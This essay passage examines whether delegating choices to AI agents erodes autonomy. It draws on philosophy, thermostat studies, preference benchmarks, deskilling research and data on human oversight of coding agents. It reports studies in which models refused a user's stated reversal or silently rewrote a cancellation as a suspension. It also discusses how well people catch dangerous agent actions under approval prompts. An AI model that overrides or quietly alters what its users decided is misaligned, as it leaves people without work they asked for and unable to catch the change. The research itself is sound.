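Nadia has not made that decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, a person who claims authority over some sphere of her life denies that anyone may exercise power there "unless she authorizes it herself". Nadia has not authorized her agent, however good its plans are. She could do so tomorrow by thinking the matter over and approving, without any change to the agent. Ruth's case is less clear. Her four years without a cancellation would count as endorsement if she looks at each plan and likes it, but not if she stopped looking in the first spring.

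A difficulty for this view is that the agent may influence the reflection that is supposed to justify it. After three years of pleasant, well-organised evenings, Owen may renew the arrangement in January because he has become someone who dislikes planning. Procedural independence is meant to exclude such cases, but it is hard for a person to tell whether an influence is alien or just part of growing older. Hildebrandt, in *Smart technologies*, adds that people often cannot foresee how these systems profile them, which makes the condition even harder to check. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and are still clearly not autonomous. Owen could partly guard against the problem by planning one month a year himself and comparing those evenings with the agent's.

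### Power that nobody can check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit asks who has power over whom, rather than what a person endorses. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes his definition of domination, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense when the person affected cannot control it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

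Sparrow concludes from the definition that people would be unfree even under a superintelligent AI that was friendly to them, since "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest it and ultimately overthrow it. He thinks nobody could do that to a machine able to outwit every attempt to limit it.

An evening planner is nothing like that, so Pettit's view implies a milder judgment of it than Brey's. Ruth is not dominated, because she can stop her agent whenever she likes, even though she never has. Whether Nadia is dominated depends on who can switch her agent off, which we are not told. If she can, she is in the same position as Ruth. If only her landlord can, she is dominated, even if she enjoys every evening.

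Owen can count as less autonomous on this view than on Dworkin's. If he had signed a ten-year contract with no way out, he might endorse it every January and still be subject to a power he could not check. Ulysses is in a better position, because his crew are following his instructions and will untie him once the ship is past the island.

The answer also depends on what "obedient" means. A machine that merely never wants to disobey could still harm its users if it changed its mind, and Sparrow counts that possibility as domination. On his view, people would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests, but he doubts that a machine with its desires fixed in that way would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and that nobody thinks this makes them less than genuine agents.

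Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument applies equally well to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in people's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. By Sparrow's reasoning, anyone who wants to be free should want God not to exist, so people who would like God to exist must reject one of his premises. This is a problem for readers who accept the premises and would like God to exist, but a consistent follower of Pettit could accept the conclusion about God. The two cases also differ in practice, because people can still decide whether to build a superintelligence.

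Pettit's account applies less to the cyclist who leaves his club because the assistant advised him to. Nobody interfered with him and he could have ignored the advice, so if he lost something, it wasn't freedom from domination.

### Influence nobody escapes

In *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, Verbeek (2009) rejects the first premise for a different reason. He argues that technology always shapes what people do and intend, so nobody decides what they want without outside influence. For example, a fast car and a wide road tempt a driver to speed even without an intelligent device. Verbeek therefore relies on Foucault's idea that people can be free while being influenced, and looks for their freedom in how they relate to the influence.

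Verbeek's best example is an experiment in the Dutch city of Tilburg with a system that stopped cars from exceeding the local speed limit. Drivers began to drive more calmly, and most came to find the system comfortable. He thinks they gave up some of their "supposed autonomy" and gained a form of freedom in return.

The drivers' enjoyment is weak evidence for this. People can get used to restrictions they would have rejected, and a comfortable driver may have stopped thinking about the limiter. Verbeek's own, more demanding standard requires users to understand how a particular technology shapes their intentions, keep some distance from it, and experiment with how they use it. Some of the Tilburg drivers may have done so, but their praise for the system does not show that they did.

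A defender of the argument from deference could also say that a wide road influences a driver without conveying anything about what she wants. Verbeek discusses a device that comes closer to doing so, the Persuasive Mirror, which distorts people's reflections to show what their recent habits may do to their health. He writes that someone who drinks less because of it is letting technology educate her rather than making a fully autonomous decision. So he and Brey describe the situation in much the same way, but they disagree about whether it is a loss, because Verbeek thinks an uninfluenced decision was never available.

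On this view Owen does well, because he has examined his agent's influence and decided what place to give it. Nadia can hardly relate to an influence she has not noticed. Her agent chooses which friends to invite, for instance, and may gradually determine who her friends are. Aydin, González Woge and Verbeek (2018), in *Technological Environmentality*, extend the theory to surroundings that act in the background. They observe that such surroundings become harder to notice in use, and their workings harder to understand. This makes the freedom Verbeek describes harder to achieve in the homes that designers of ambient intelligence wanted to build.

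### When an assistant degrades autonomy

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher distinguishes responsibility for an achievement from control over one's choices. Someone whose robot vacuums the house can take credit for buying the robot, but not for the vacuuming. Danaher thinks this loss of credit is perfectly acceptable for some chores. He then uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy to examine whether assistants also threaten people's control over their choices.

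*Rationality* requires a choice to rest on reasons the person can understand. A user might fail to meet this condition if an assistant whose workings are obscure gave her only one recommendation each time and she always followed it without question. But she may still have a reason she understands for deferring to it, such as its good record. Danaher sees a serious problem only if deference becomes completely automatic.

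An assistant can help with *optionality*, which requires an adequate range of valuable options. A person faced with thousands of films, books or concerts may be unable to compare them, but she can choose from a list of five that suit her tastes. By the same reasoning, Nadia would have more autonomy if her agent offered her three plans for Friday instead of one.

*Independence* requires freedom from coercion and manipulation, and Danaher finds this condition the most challenging. An assistant could gradually nudge its user towards preferences that are not of her own making. Danaher answers, much as Verbeek does, that culture has always shaped preferences, and that the Church once had a more pervasive and restrictive influence on ordinary Europeans. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is new, but a long-standing influence can still be unacceptable, as the Church's was to the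 people who fought for freedom from it.

Danaher concludes that assistants are not a unique threat to autonomy and that people should avoid "a narrative of helplessness". Only the person using an assistant can judge whether a choice has made her happy, and she can use that judgement to veto the assistant or stop using it. This works well for Owen but less well for Ruth, who is happy with her evenings and so never has a reason to ask whether she would have chosen them.

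Danaher also defends people like Ruth with what he calls the paradox of internal automaticity. People do many things without thinking, such as driving a familiar route or answering "I love you" by reflex. If bypassing conscious thought through habit is acceptable, it is hard to see why bypassing it with a machine should be wrong. He considers the objection that habits are more under a person's own control, but points out that many habits also come from outside, such as automatic deference to social superiors.

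However, if Ruth went to the same film club every Thursday out of habit, she would be repeating a choice she had once made. Her agent makes new choices every week, so when she accepts them without thinking, she is accepting decisions she has never considered. A habit also tends to fail visibly when circumstances change, such as when the film club closes, whereas the agent would book something else.

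Ruth's inattention is not entirely her own doing, either. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), an essay on outsourcing thought to AI, argues that products that give polished answers by default and hide their reasoning discourage people from questioning those answers, so it is a mistake to treat the problem as one of self-control. An agent that showed Ruth a finished plan with a cancel button would make it easiest for her to accept the plan, whereas one that asked what sort of week she had had would give her a chance to form a view.

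### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Nadia, who never asked | Owen, who chose knowingly | Ruth, who never overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from deference | Loses freedom by relying on the agent | Loses freedom by relying on the agent | Loses freedom by relying on the agent |
| Endorsement | Not self-governing here until she reflects and approves | Self-governing, if the agent has not distorted his reflection | Self-governing only if she still stands behind the arrangement |
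| Non-domination | Free only if she can stop the agent | Free as long as he can leave | Free |
| Mediation | Not free while the influence goes unnoticed | Free | Free only if she still thinks about the influence |
| Danaher's use of Raz | Doubtful, with one option and no reasons given | Little threat | Threatened if her deference has become automatic |

The other views broadly agree that Owen can keep his autonomy, and their agreement is the best evidence against the argument from deference in its general form. If he loses freedom, so does anyone who asks a well-read friend to choose a novel for them. Some people may accept that, but a loss so common and mild doesn't justify the word "master".

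The views differ more over Ruth. For Pettit, what matters is whether she has the power to intervene, while for the others it is mostly what goes on in her mind. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, distinguishes having the capacity to govern one's conduct from successfully exercising it. Ruth keeps the capacity as long as she remembers how to plan an evening, but she may not be exercising it. Darwall also separates several kinds of autonomy, including acting on one's own most cherished values and acting on what one believes are the weightiest reasons. Owen does both when he leaves his diary to the agent so that he can paint. If Ruth has stopped forming any view of how she wants to spend her time, it is hard to say which of her values or reasons the evenings reflect, even though she enjoys them.

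The argument from deference is therefore most convincing when people let a machine's judgement replace their own without deciding to. It applies better to what may have happened to Ruth than to delegation in general.

### Whether control is valuable in itself

All three people enjoy their evenings, so none of them has lost anything if control is only a means to good results. Nyholm (2022) observes in *A new control problem* that discussions of AI usually treat control as a means to safety, but that people also value some kinds of control as ends. They admire a gymnast's mastery of her body and a violinist's mastery of the instrument. Kant counted self-control as part of a person's "inner worth", and many philosophers regard it as a virtue. Control over other people, by contrast, is usually bad in itself.

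Nyholm asks whether control over AI could be a form of self-control. If an AI agent pursues its user's goals, one can see it as an extension of the user's own agency, so that the user acts through it. This would undermine the second premise of the argument from deference, because Owen would be relying on part of himself, as he does when he relies on his memory, rather than deferring to "another intelligent agent". On the same view, losing control of the agent would be a failure of self-control, which Nyholm compares to losing control of one's car after drinking too much.

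But not every agent is plausibly part of its user. Aydin and colleagues report the philosopher Robert Clowes's proposal that a technology can count as a proper part of a person only if it fits her particular patterns of use and she can, to some degree, inspect, police and revise it. Owen's agent might qualify. Nadia's fits her tastes, but she has never inspected or revised it, so it looks much more like something separate from her.

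Even if control is valuable in itself, more of it is not necessarily better. Nyholm recommends moderation, noting that people call someone a "control freak" for wanting too much control. He also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who includes control over one's environment among the capabilities that make up a good life, by which she means rights to take part in politics, to work and to own property. Nussbaum's account therefore supports Ruth's right to cancel her plans more strongly than it supports Ruth making them all herself.

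Like the man who loves cooking, people can lose something by delegating even when their autonomy is intact. Danaher imagines asking an assistant on Monday to send his partner affectionate messages at three random times that week. He means every word, he chose the arrangement and he could cancel it. But if such a message is valuable partly because the sender is thinking of her at that moment, the assistant's messages lack that part of the value.

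## Can machines tell what people want?

The agents that planned evenings for Nadia, Owen and Ruth guessed right because the examples were written that way. Much of the dispute about control depends on whether real machines can do the same, which is a factual question. A machine that often guesses wrong about what its users want causes the first loss on Brey's list.

### Reading desires from behaviour

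In 2007, Søraker and Brey distinguished three ways a device can link what people do to what they want. The manufacturer can fix the link, as with the Clapper, which switches the lights on or off when somebody claps. The user can set it, for example by recording a voice command on a mobile phone. Or the device can learn it by observing the user. Their example of learning comes from the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who imagined a bedroom system that treats restless rolling in the morning as a sign that the sleeper will soon want coffee.

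Ambient intelligence relies on learned links so that people don't have to set up devices or give them orders. But someone who rolls over in bed may mean nothing by it, unlike someone who claps to give the Clapper an order. A learned link works only if behaviour reliably shows what people want, and Søraker and Brey report a near-consensus in psychology and the philosophy of mind that it does not.

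In their example, a woman who wants coffee will pick up the cup in front of her only if she believes it contains coffee and doesn't think the coffee is poisoned or hot enough to burn her. If she does pick it up, she may instead want the cup itself, think it contains tea, or be moving it away from a child who might spill it. Longer observation rules out some of these explanations. If she drinks from the cup at eight every morning, she is probably not protecting it from a child. But a record of her habits is least useful when she has a reason to do something different.

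Søraker and Brey expected this weakness to cause four problems, one of which was that people would adapt to the device. They thought the software was unlikely to be cleverer than most pets, so its users would have to give clear, predictable signals, as pet owners do. This habit might carry over to situations without a device, especially among children.

Devices that learn what people want also work better for people who use them alone. A television that has adapted to one viewer may lose that adaptation when somebody else starts watching, which gives each person a reason to have their own. If one person wants a football match and another wants a film, the television can't choose something in between, as a heating system can with temperature.

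A third problem is that gestures and facial expressions vary between cultures, so a device designed in one country may misread people from another, or lead them to copy its designers' body language.

The remaining problem is that many people cannot or will not configure a device. Søraker and Brey raise this problem too, in reply to the proposal of a manual override. They call the proposal somewhat question-begging, because a device that is supposed to work unnoticed has failed if its users constantly have to correct it. Many people never learned to program a video recorder and would probably go along with whatever an intelligent device required. In a shared building, the few who knew how to adjust the device would have more influence than everyone else. The reply is weaker for a machine that needs correcting only twice a year.

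### Living with a learning thermostat

The Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning, went on sale there in 2011. It built a weekly schedule from its owner's adjustments and used a motion sensor to save energy when nobody seemed to be at home. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

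The Nest thermostat recorded what people did but not why. One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat learned the change as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said, and he was thinking of removing it.

Other participants changed their behaviour to suit the device, as Søraker and Brey had predicted. A man working at home found that the temperature had risen to about 80°F (27°C) because the sensor had not detected him. He switched the function off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. Another participant erased the first schedule the Nest learned from him, which was "all over the map", and then made no more than three adjustments a day. A professor set his household's schedule by hand so that the Nest would not learn from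 his family, whose temperature choices he thought were wasteful. Søraker and Brey had expected technically confident users like him to gain influence over the rest of the household.

Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought the learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Most participants were satisfied with the product overall, but mainly because its clear display and phone app made direct control easier, which involves no guessing. Nearly all the main users were men with a strong interest in technology, so less technical households might have had more trouble.

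People can be hard to predict even when they set a machine's schedule themselves. *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2021) analysed experiments that randomly assigned 1,379 Californian households to be offered a free smart thermostat or to receive none. Owners could program the thermostat and control it by phone, but it did not learn their preferences. The thermostat had no clear effect on energy use, and the data make savings above about 4 per cent for electricity or 3 per cent for gas unlikely.

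The owners had chosen sensible schedules and then frequently overrode them with settings that used more energy. If an owner had scheduled 19 degrees and was now asking for 22, a machine that knew about both choices would still have to work out whether the owner wanted to keep to the schedule or be warmer.

### What language changes

Søraker and Brey were writing about devices that observe silent behaviour, but people can now tell an AI agent that they set the temperature low for a guest who leaves on Sunday. Yang and Newman had suggested letting users flag unusual adjustments so that the thermostat would not learn from them, and users can now do this with an ordinary sentence.

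Giving instructions in ordinary language largely solves one of the four problems, the inability to configure a device, because someone who cannot program a schedule can describe one. But it does not make people willing to do so. Dimitrios, the office worker who never updated his call-answering device, might also fail to mention that his priorities had changed.

The other three problems remain in milder forms. People no longer need exaggerated movements to make themselves understood, although they may learn to phrase requests in whatever way works best. An agent with one person's profile still suits that person better than the rest of the family, though it could ask the others what they want. Words are less ambiguous than gestures, but cultures also differ in how directly people state their wishes.

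Language also helps reduce the uncertainty in the coffee example, since the woman can say why she wants the cup. But people rarely say everything they want. Someone who asks an agent to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow has left out the name, the time and the number of guests. The agent can find the name in past bookings, but it has to ask about the rest.

### Tests of guessing

In *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models can infer from a person's daily life. They collected 28 to 44 days of logs from each of 42 people, three quarters of them in the United States, and added about as many synthetic events as real ones. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 models tried to predict their answers.

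Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8 per cent. With the full logs they averaged 47.2 per cent, and the best reached 55.0 per cent. Even these scores may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues had planted clues to the survey answers in the synthetic events. When they removed those events, four models' scores fell by 2 to 11 points.

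OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all, 73.2 per cent. But in that test it also had a description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers, so the score does not show what a machine could learn from observation alone.

The test counts each participant's own answer as correct. This is a reasonable way to measure obedience to people's wishes. But some proponents of ambient intelligence hoped for a machine that knows people better than they know themselves, and the test cannot detect one because it counts any disagreement with the participant as an error.

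Zhang and colleagues also tested how well ten models, none among the newest, could predict when people would want help. Participants wanted help at 111 of 254 moments. The best model scored 70.5 per cent on a measure that penalises both unwanted offers and missed opportunities to help, a modest improvement on the roughly 61 per cent that a program would have scored by offering help every time.

### Tests of asking

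*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ohio State University and Apple, tested whether agents ask the user when they need to. Seven agents carried out 130 tasks on a simulated phone for a fictional user with 3,051 recorded past activities. Another language model played the user. Each task left out some details. The agent could infer some from the record but could learn others only by asking the user.

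The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6 per cent of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right in only 47.7 per cent of the tasks. No agent asked for more than about 44 per cent of the details it could learn only by asking. One agent booking a round trip accepted the dates already in the app without treating them as the user's choice. Ning and colleagues had chosen the right answers so that defaults and guesses would usually fail, which makes the test harder than many everyday requests.

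Agents did better when they had to look for missing details before starting. With this step, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85 per cent of the details it needed from the user, up from 26 per cent, and its success rate rose from 39 to 54 per cent. It also consulted the user 1.37 times per task instead of 0.24, and more than half of its requests for information were unnecessary or repeated. For a restaurant booking, one or two questions seem acceptable in return for that improvement, and they are far from the constant correction that Søraker and Brey feared. The same number of questions would be intolerable every time someone turned on a light. In the delegation model, asking reduces the error *s* but requires effort from the user.

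Giving an agent more information about its user had a mixed effect. With 50 relevant past events, Qwen3.8-27B got 63 per cent of the inferable details right, compared with 35 per cent with no history, and it asked fewer unnecessary questions. But with the full history it asked for only 21 per cent of the details missing from the record, down from 34 per cent. An agent that has more information about a person's past may therefore be more likely to guess when it should ask.

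### When people change their minds

A person's history can also mislead an agent when what the person wants has changed. In Ning and colleagues' test, agents made more mistakes about the user's choices when an instruction contradicted an old habit or the habit had recently changed, although only 21 tasks covered these cases. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations between people and language models, also found that models had difficulty when people's preferences changed.

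In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether models follow a new direction when the user states it outright. Six models each talked with a simulated executive for ten rounds about removing an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course and asked for a message carrying out the new decision, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. Five of the models also received the request without the earlier conversation, and they wrote the message every time. After the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45.

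Some models changed the decision instead of refusing. In another scenario, a founder who had planned to list a company on the stock market decided to keep it private and asked the model to write an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did so. Another 45 contained no email, and 36 contained an email announcing a pause or delay instead.

Yang then tested how people respond to such changes, using 360 participants and an assistant with scripted replies. Participants wrote a letter supporting an imaginary investment, later chose to withdraw from it, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without marking the difference. Forty-five people sent it, and only seven sent a real cancellation. When the assistant supplied the cancellation letter as requested, 53 of 60 participants sent it.

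Not all of the 45 had been tricked into acting against their wishes. Thirty-four said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, and 43 per cent of the people with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring one. The clearest failures were with the other 11, who sent the suspension letter and then said that they wanted to cancel. The assistant corrected the letter for anyone who pointed out that it should announce a withdrawal, but people could do this only if they noticed the problem.

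In other groups, the assistant openly challenged the decision or asked whether the participant wanted its opinion. Only 47 to 61 per cent of these participants sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Open disagreement therefore made people less likely to send a letter but did not change the content of the letters they sent.

These results expose a risk in the disobedient machine that Milli and colleagues defended. Their model assumes that a person's preferences stay the same, so an espresso ordered after forty evenings of decaffeinated coffee looks like a mistake, though it could reflect a new preference. The machine can find out by asking. If it silently made decaf instead, it would follow the old preference even if the person's preference had changed.

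### Better guesses and less trust

Brey predicted that as machines got better at guessing what people want, they might become harder to understand, and that people might trust them less as a result.

The Nest is evidence that a machine need not be very intelligent to be hard to understand. Several participants thought it only memorised their adjustments, yet people struggled to work out what it had learned or why it had stopped learning. Language models are far more capable and can give reasons in plain words, so a system that ordered two hundred bottles of Chardonnay could explain why. But its explanation might be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues' models explained why a person would want help, their explanations matched the person's own reason less than 40 per cent of the time. Even a wrong explanation can be useful if the buyer can check it. If the system said the wine was for a party she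 wasn't giving, she would know to cancel the order.

The evidence on trust is mixed. One Nest owner wrote that its brief instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". He did not expect good results from a system he knew so little about, and thought it easier to set the schedule himself. This fits Brey's prediction, but he had also found the learned schedule unsatisfactory, so obscurity was not the only possible cause of his distrust. The man whom the motion sensor had failed to detect kept that function off even after his air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He was reacting to the sensor's mistake, and might have kept trusting a more accurate one.

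Yang's experiment points to the opposite danger, that people may trust a machine too much. Participants who received the altered letter rated the assistant's attempts to change their minds at 2.4 out of 7, about the same as those whose assistant had obeyed (2.6). Neither study tested whether making a machine more accurate reduces trust, so Brey's prediction remains open. But people can rely on a machine without understanding what it has done, and then they lose control without distrusting it.

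Yang recommends that an assistant disclose, outside the document, any important departure from the user's request and get explicit approval for it. The 11 participants might have learned from a one-line notice that this letter was wrong, but they would not have learned it from a general account of how the software works.

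## Can people supervise what they have delegated, and do they feel in control?

Some people in the letter experiment failed to correct the assistant because they didn't notice what it had changed. Tennenhouse's plan to move people "above the loop" depends on supervisors who can tell when to step in and still know what to do once they step in. Supervising well is different from feeling in control, and most studies measure only one of the two.

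### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can add to the problems of the people who run it. The paper covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers often saw human operators as unreliable and tried to do without them. But they could automate only the tasks they understood well enough, so operators still had to do the rest, including handling breakdowns that nobody had foreseen.

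The operators then had to check that the automatic system was working and take over when it wasn't. Bainbridge thought automation made both jobs harder.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators can change the output of a process by hand smoothly, with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect. Someone who has only watched the machine for years may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Such a person also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but an operator answering an alarm has to act without that preparation.

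When checking a machine, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also calls monitoring an "impossible task" when a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator cannot reliably tell a good decision from a bad one.

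This last argument is too strong for tasks whose results are easy to check. Someone who cannot write a program to sort a thousand invoices by date can still quickly see whether they are in order. The argument applies much better to an agent that gives savings advice, since the client may not learn for ten years whether the advice was good.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Machines should fail obviously, because a control system that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can fix it. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. Where stopping is easy and does little harm, the system should shut itself down. This works for a home heating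 system, because the family can wear warmer clothes until it is repaired, but not for an aircraft in flight or an AI agent that is halfway through moving a family's savings between accounts.

Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Some people at the time also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. The same problem could arise with AI agents. Many of the programmers who now supervise them know how to write software themselves, but their successors may not.

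### Do people lose skill?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether an examination used AI. The study could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

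Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

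The patients in the later period, however, were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they could not adjust for every difference between the periods. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The heavier workload, rather than AI, may have made doctors look less carefully. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their first rates had been high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was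 responsible.

In the study, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before AI arrived and 0.063 after). When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, no better than before it arrived. So if these doctors lost some skill, there is no sign that they got better results in return.

The decline may also reflect a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. The doctors had been practising for 27.6 years on average, and they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors' attention could recover.

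A Norwegian trial supports this reading. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
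|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning, after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI.

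The trial cannot rule out a small lasting loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. They had also gained many months of practice since the start, which could have hidden a decline. But the confidence intervals for both groups exclude a lasting fall as large as the one in Poland, although the comparison is inexact because the trial measured the odds of finding a polyp and the Polish study measured the odds of finding an adenoma.

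There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026 that does not reflect the Norwegian trial, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Both colonoscopy studies are also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, which was about people who stop doing a task altogether, because the doctors still guided the camera and looked at the screen themselves. The results suggest that getting used to help can make people less careful without it, at least for a while, but we can infer little from them about a family whose agent has handled all its paperwork for ten years.

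### How people oversee AI agents

People who program with AI agents supervise them every day, and the companies that make the agents can measure how they do it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

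People who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By around 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from a user's request until the agent stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

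Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, which fits this interpretation. Also consistent with it, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

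The difference may have other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Someone who approves every step can also stop the agent by refusing the next one, so new users have less need to interrupt. And the figures measure only how often people stepped in, so a user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns may be catching nearly every serious mistake or hardly any.

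Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch dangerous actions. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

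In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of such requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. They may find a plan more worth reading than repeated requests to run routine commands, but they may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with.

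Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Willison (2026), an outside developer, commented on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant requests will not make people behave safely, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the replacement.

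### Lost control or better-aimed supervision

People who approve fewer actions have less direct control, because they decide fewer of the steps. Whether they also have less supervisory control depends on how effective their reviews were. If people stop only one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the day goes on, they lose little supervisory control when they get fewer approval requests. They may gain some if they use the attention this frees to check the plan and the result. A fall in approvals is therefore poor evidence that people have lost supervisory control.

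It is not good evidence of better supervision either. Anthropic's figures are consistent with experienced users directing their attention well, but confirming this would require counting the mistakes that each group missed. The result might also differ outside programming. A programmer can run the software, see whether it works and restore an earlier version, but a patient whose agent has summarised her medical records may need a doctor's knowledge to spot what it left out.

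Interrupting also cannot replace approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for outside customers were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample of nearly a million. It would make sense for people to stop approving routine steps and keep approving irreversible ones, but the overall rate of automatic approval does not show whether they do.

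Supervision also depends partly on the agent. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than its users interrupted it. Asking helps if the agent recognises when it needs an answer, but the agents that Ning and colleagues tested failed to ask for most of the details that only the user could supply.

Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the automated check instead of step-by-step approval. The experienced users in the earlier data had usually watched the agent work one action at a time before they let it run. If that taught them when to interrupt, new users may need another way to learn it, much as Bainbridge's later operators would have needed a simulator.

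### Early studies of the feeling of control

Researchers asked how delegation feels long before there were AI agents. *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?* (Barkhuus and Dey, 2003) compared three kinds of mobile phone service: those that users set up themselves, those that detect a change in the situation and let the user decide what to do, and those that act on the change automatically. For example, a phone could have a silent setting, suggest silence when a meeting starts, or go silent by itself. In this small study of imagined services, people felt less in control with the two kinds that responded to the situation, but preferred them to the kind they had to set up. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a good deal of independence in a machine if it is useful enough to make up for the lost control.

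Ball and Callaghan, at the University of Essex, ran a survey in 2011 and then trials in 2012 in which people could adjust how much a smart environment did by itself. Preferences varied between people and between parts of the system, which supported making the level of automation adjustable rather than the same for everybody.

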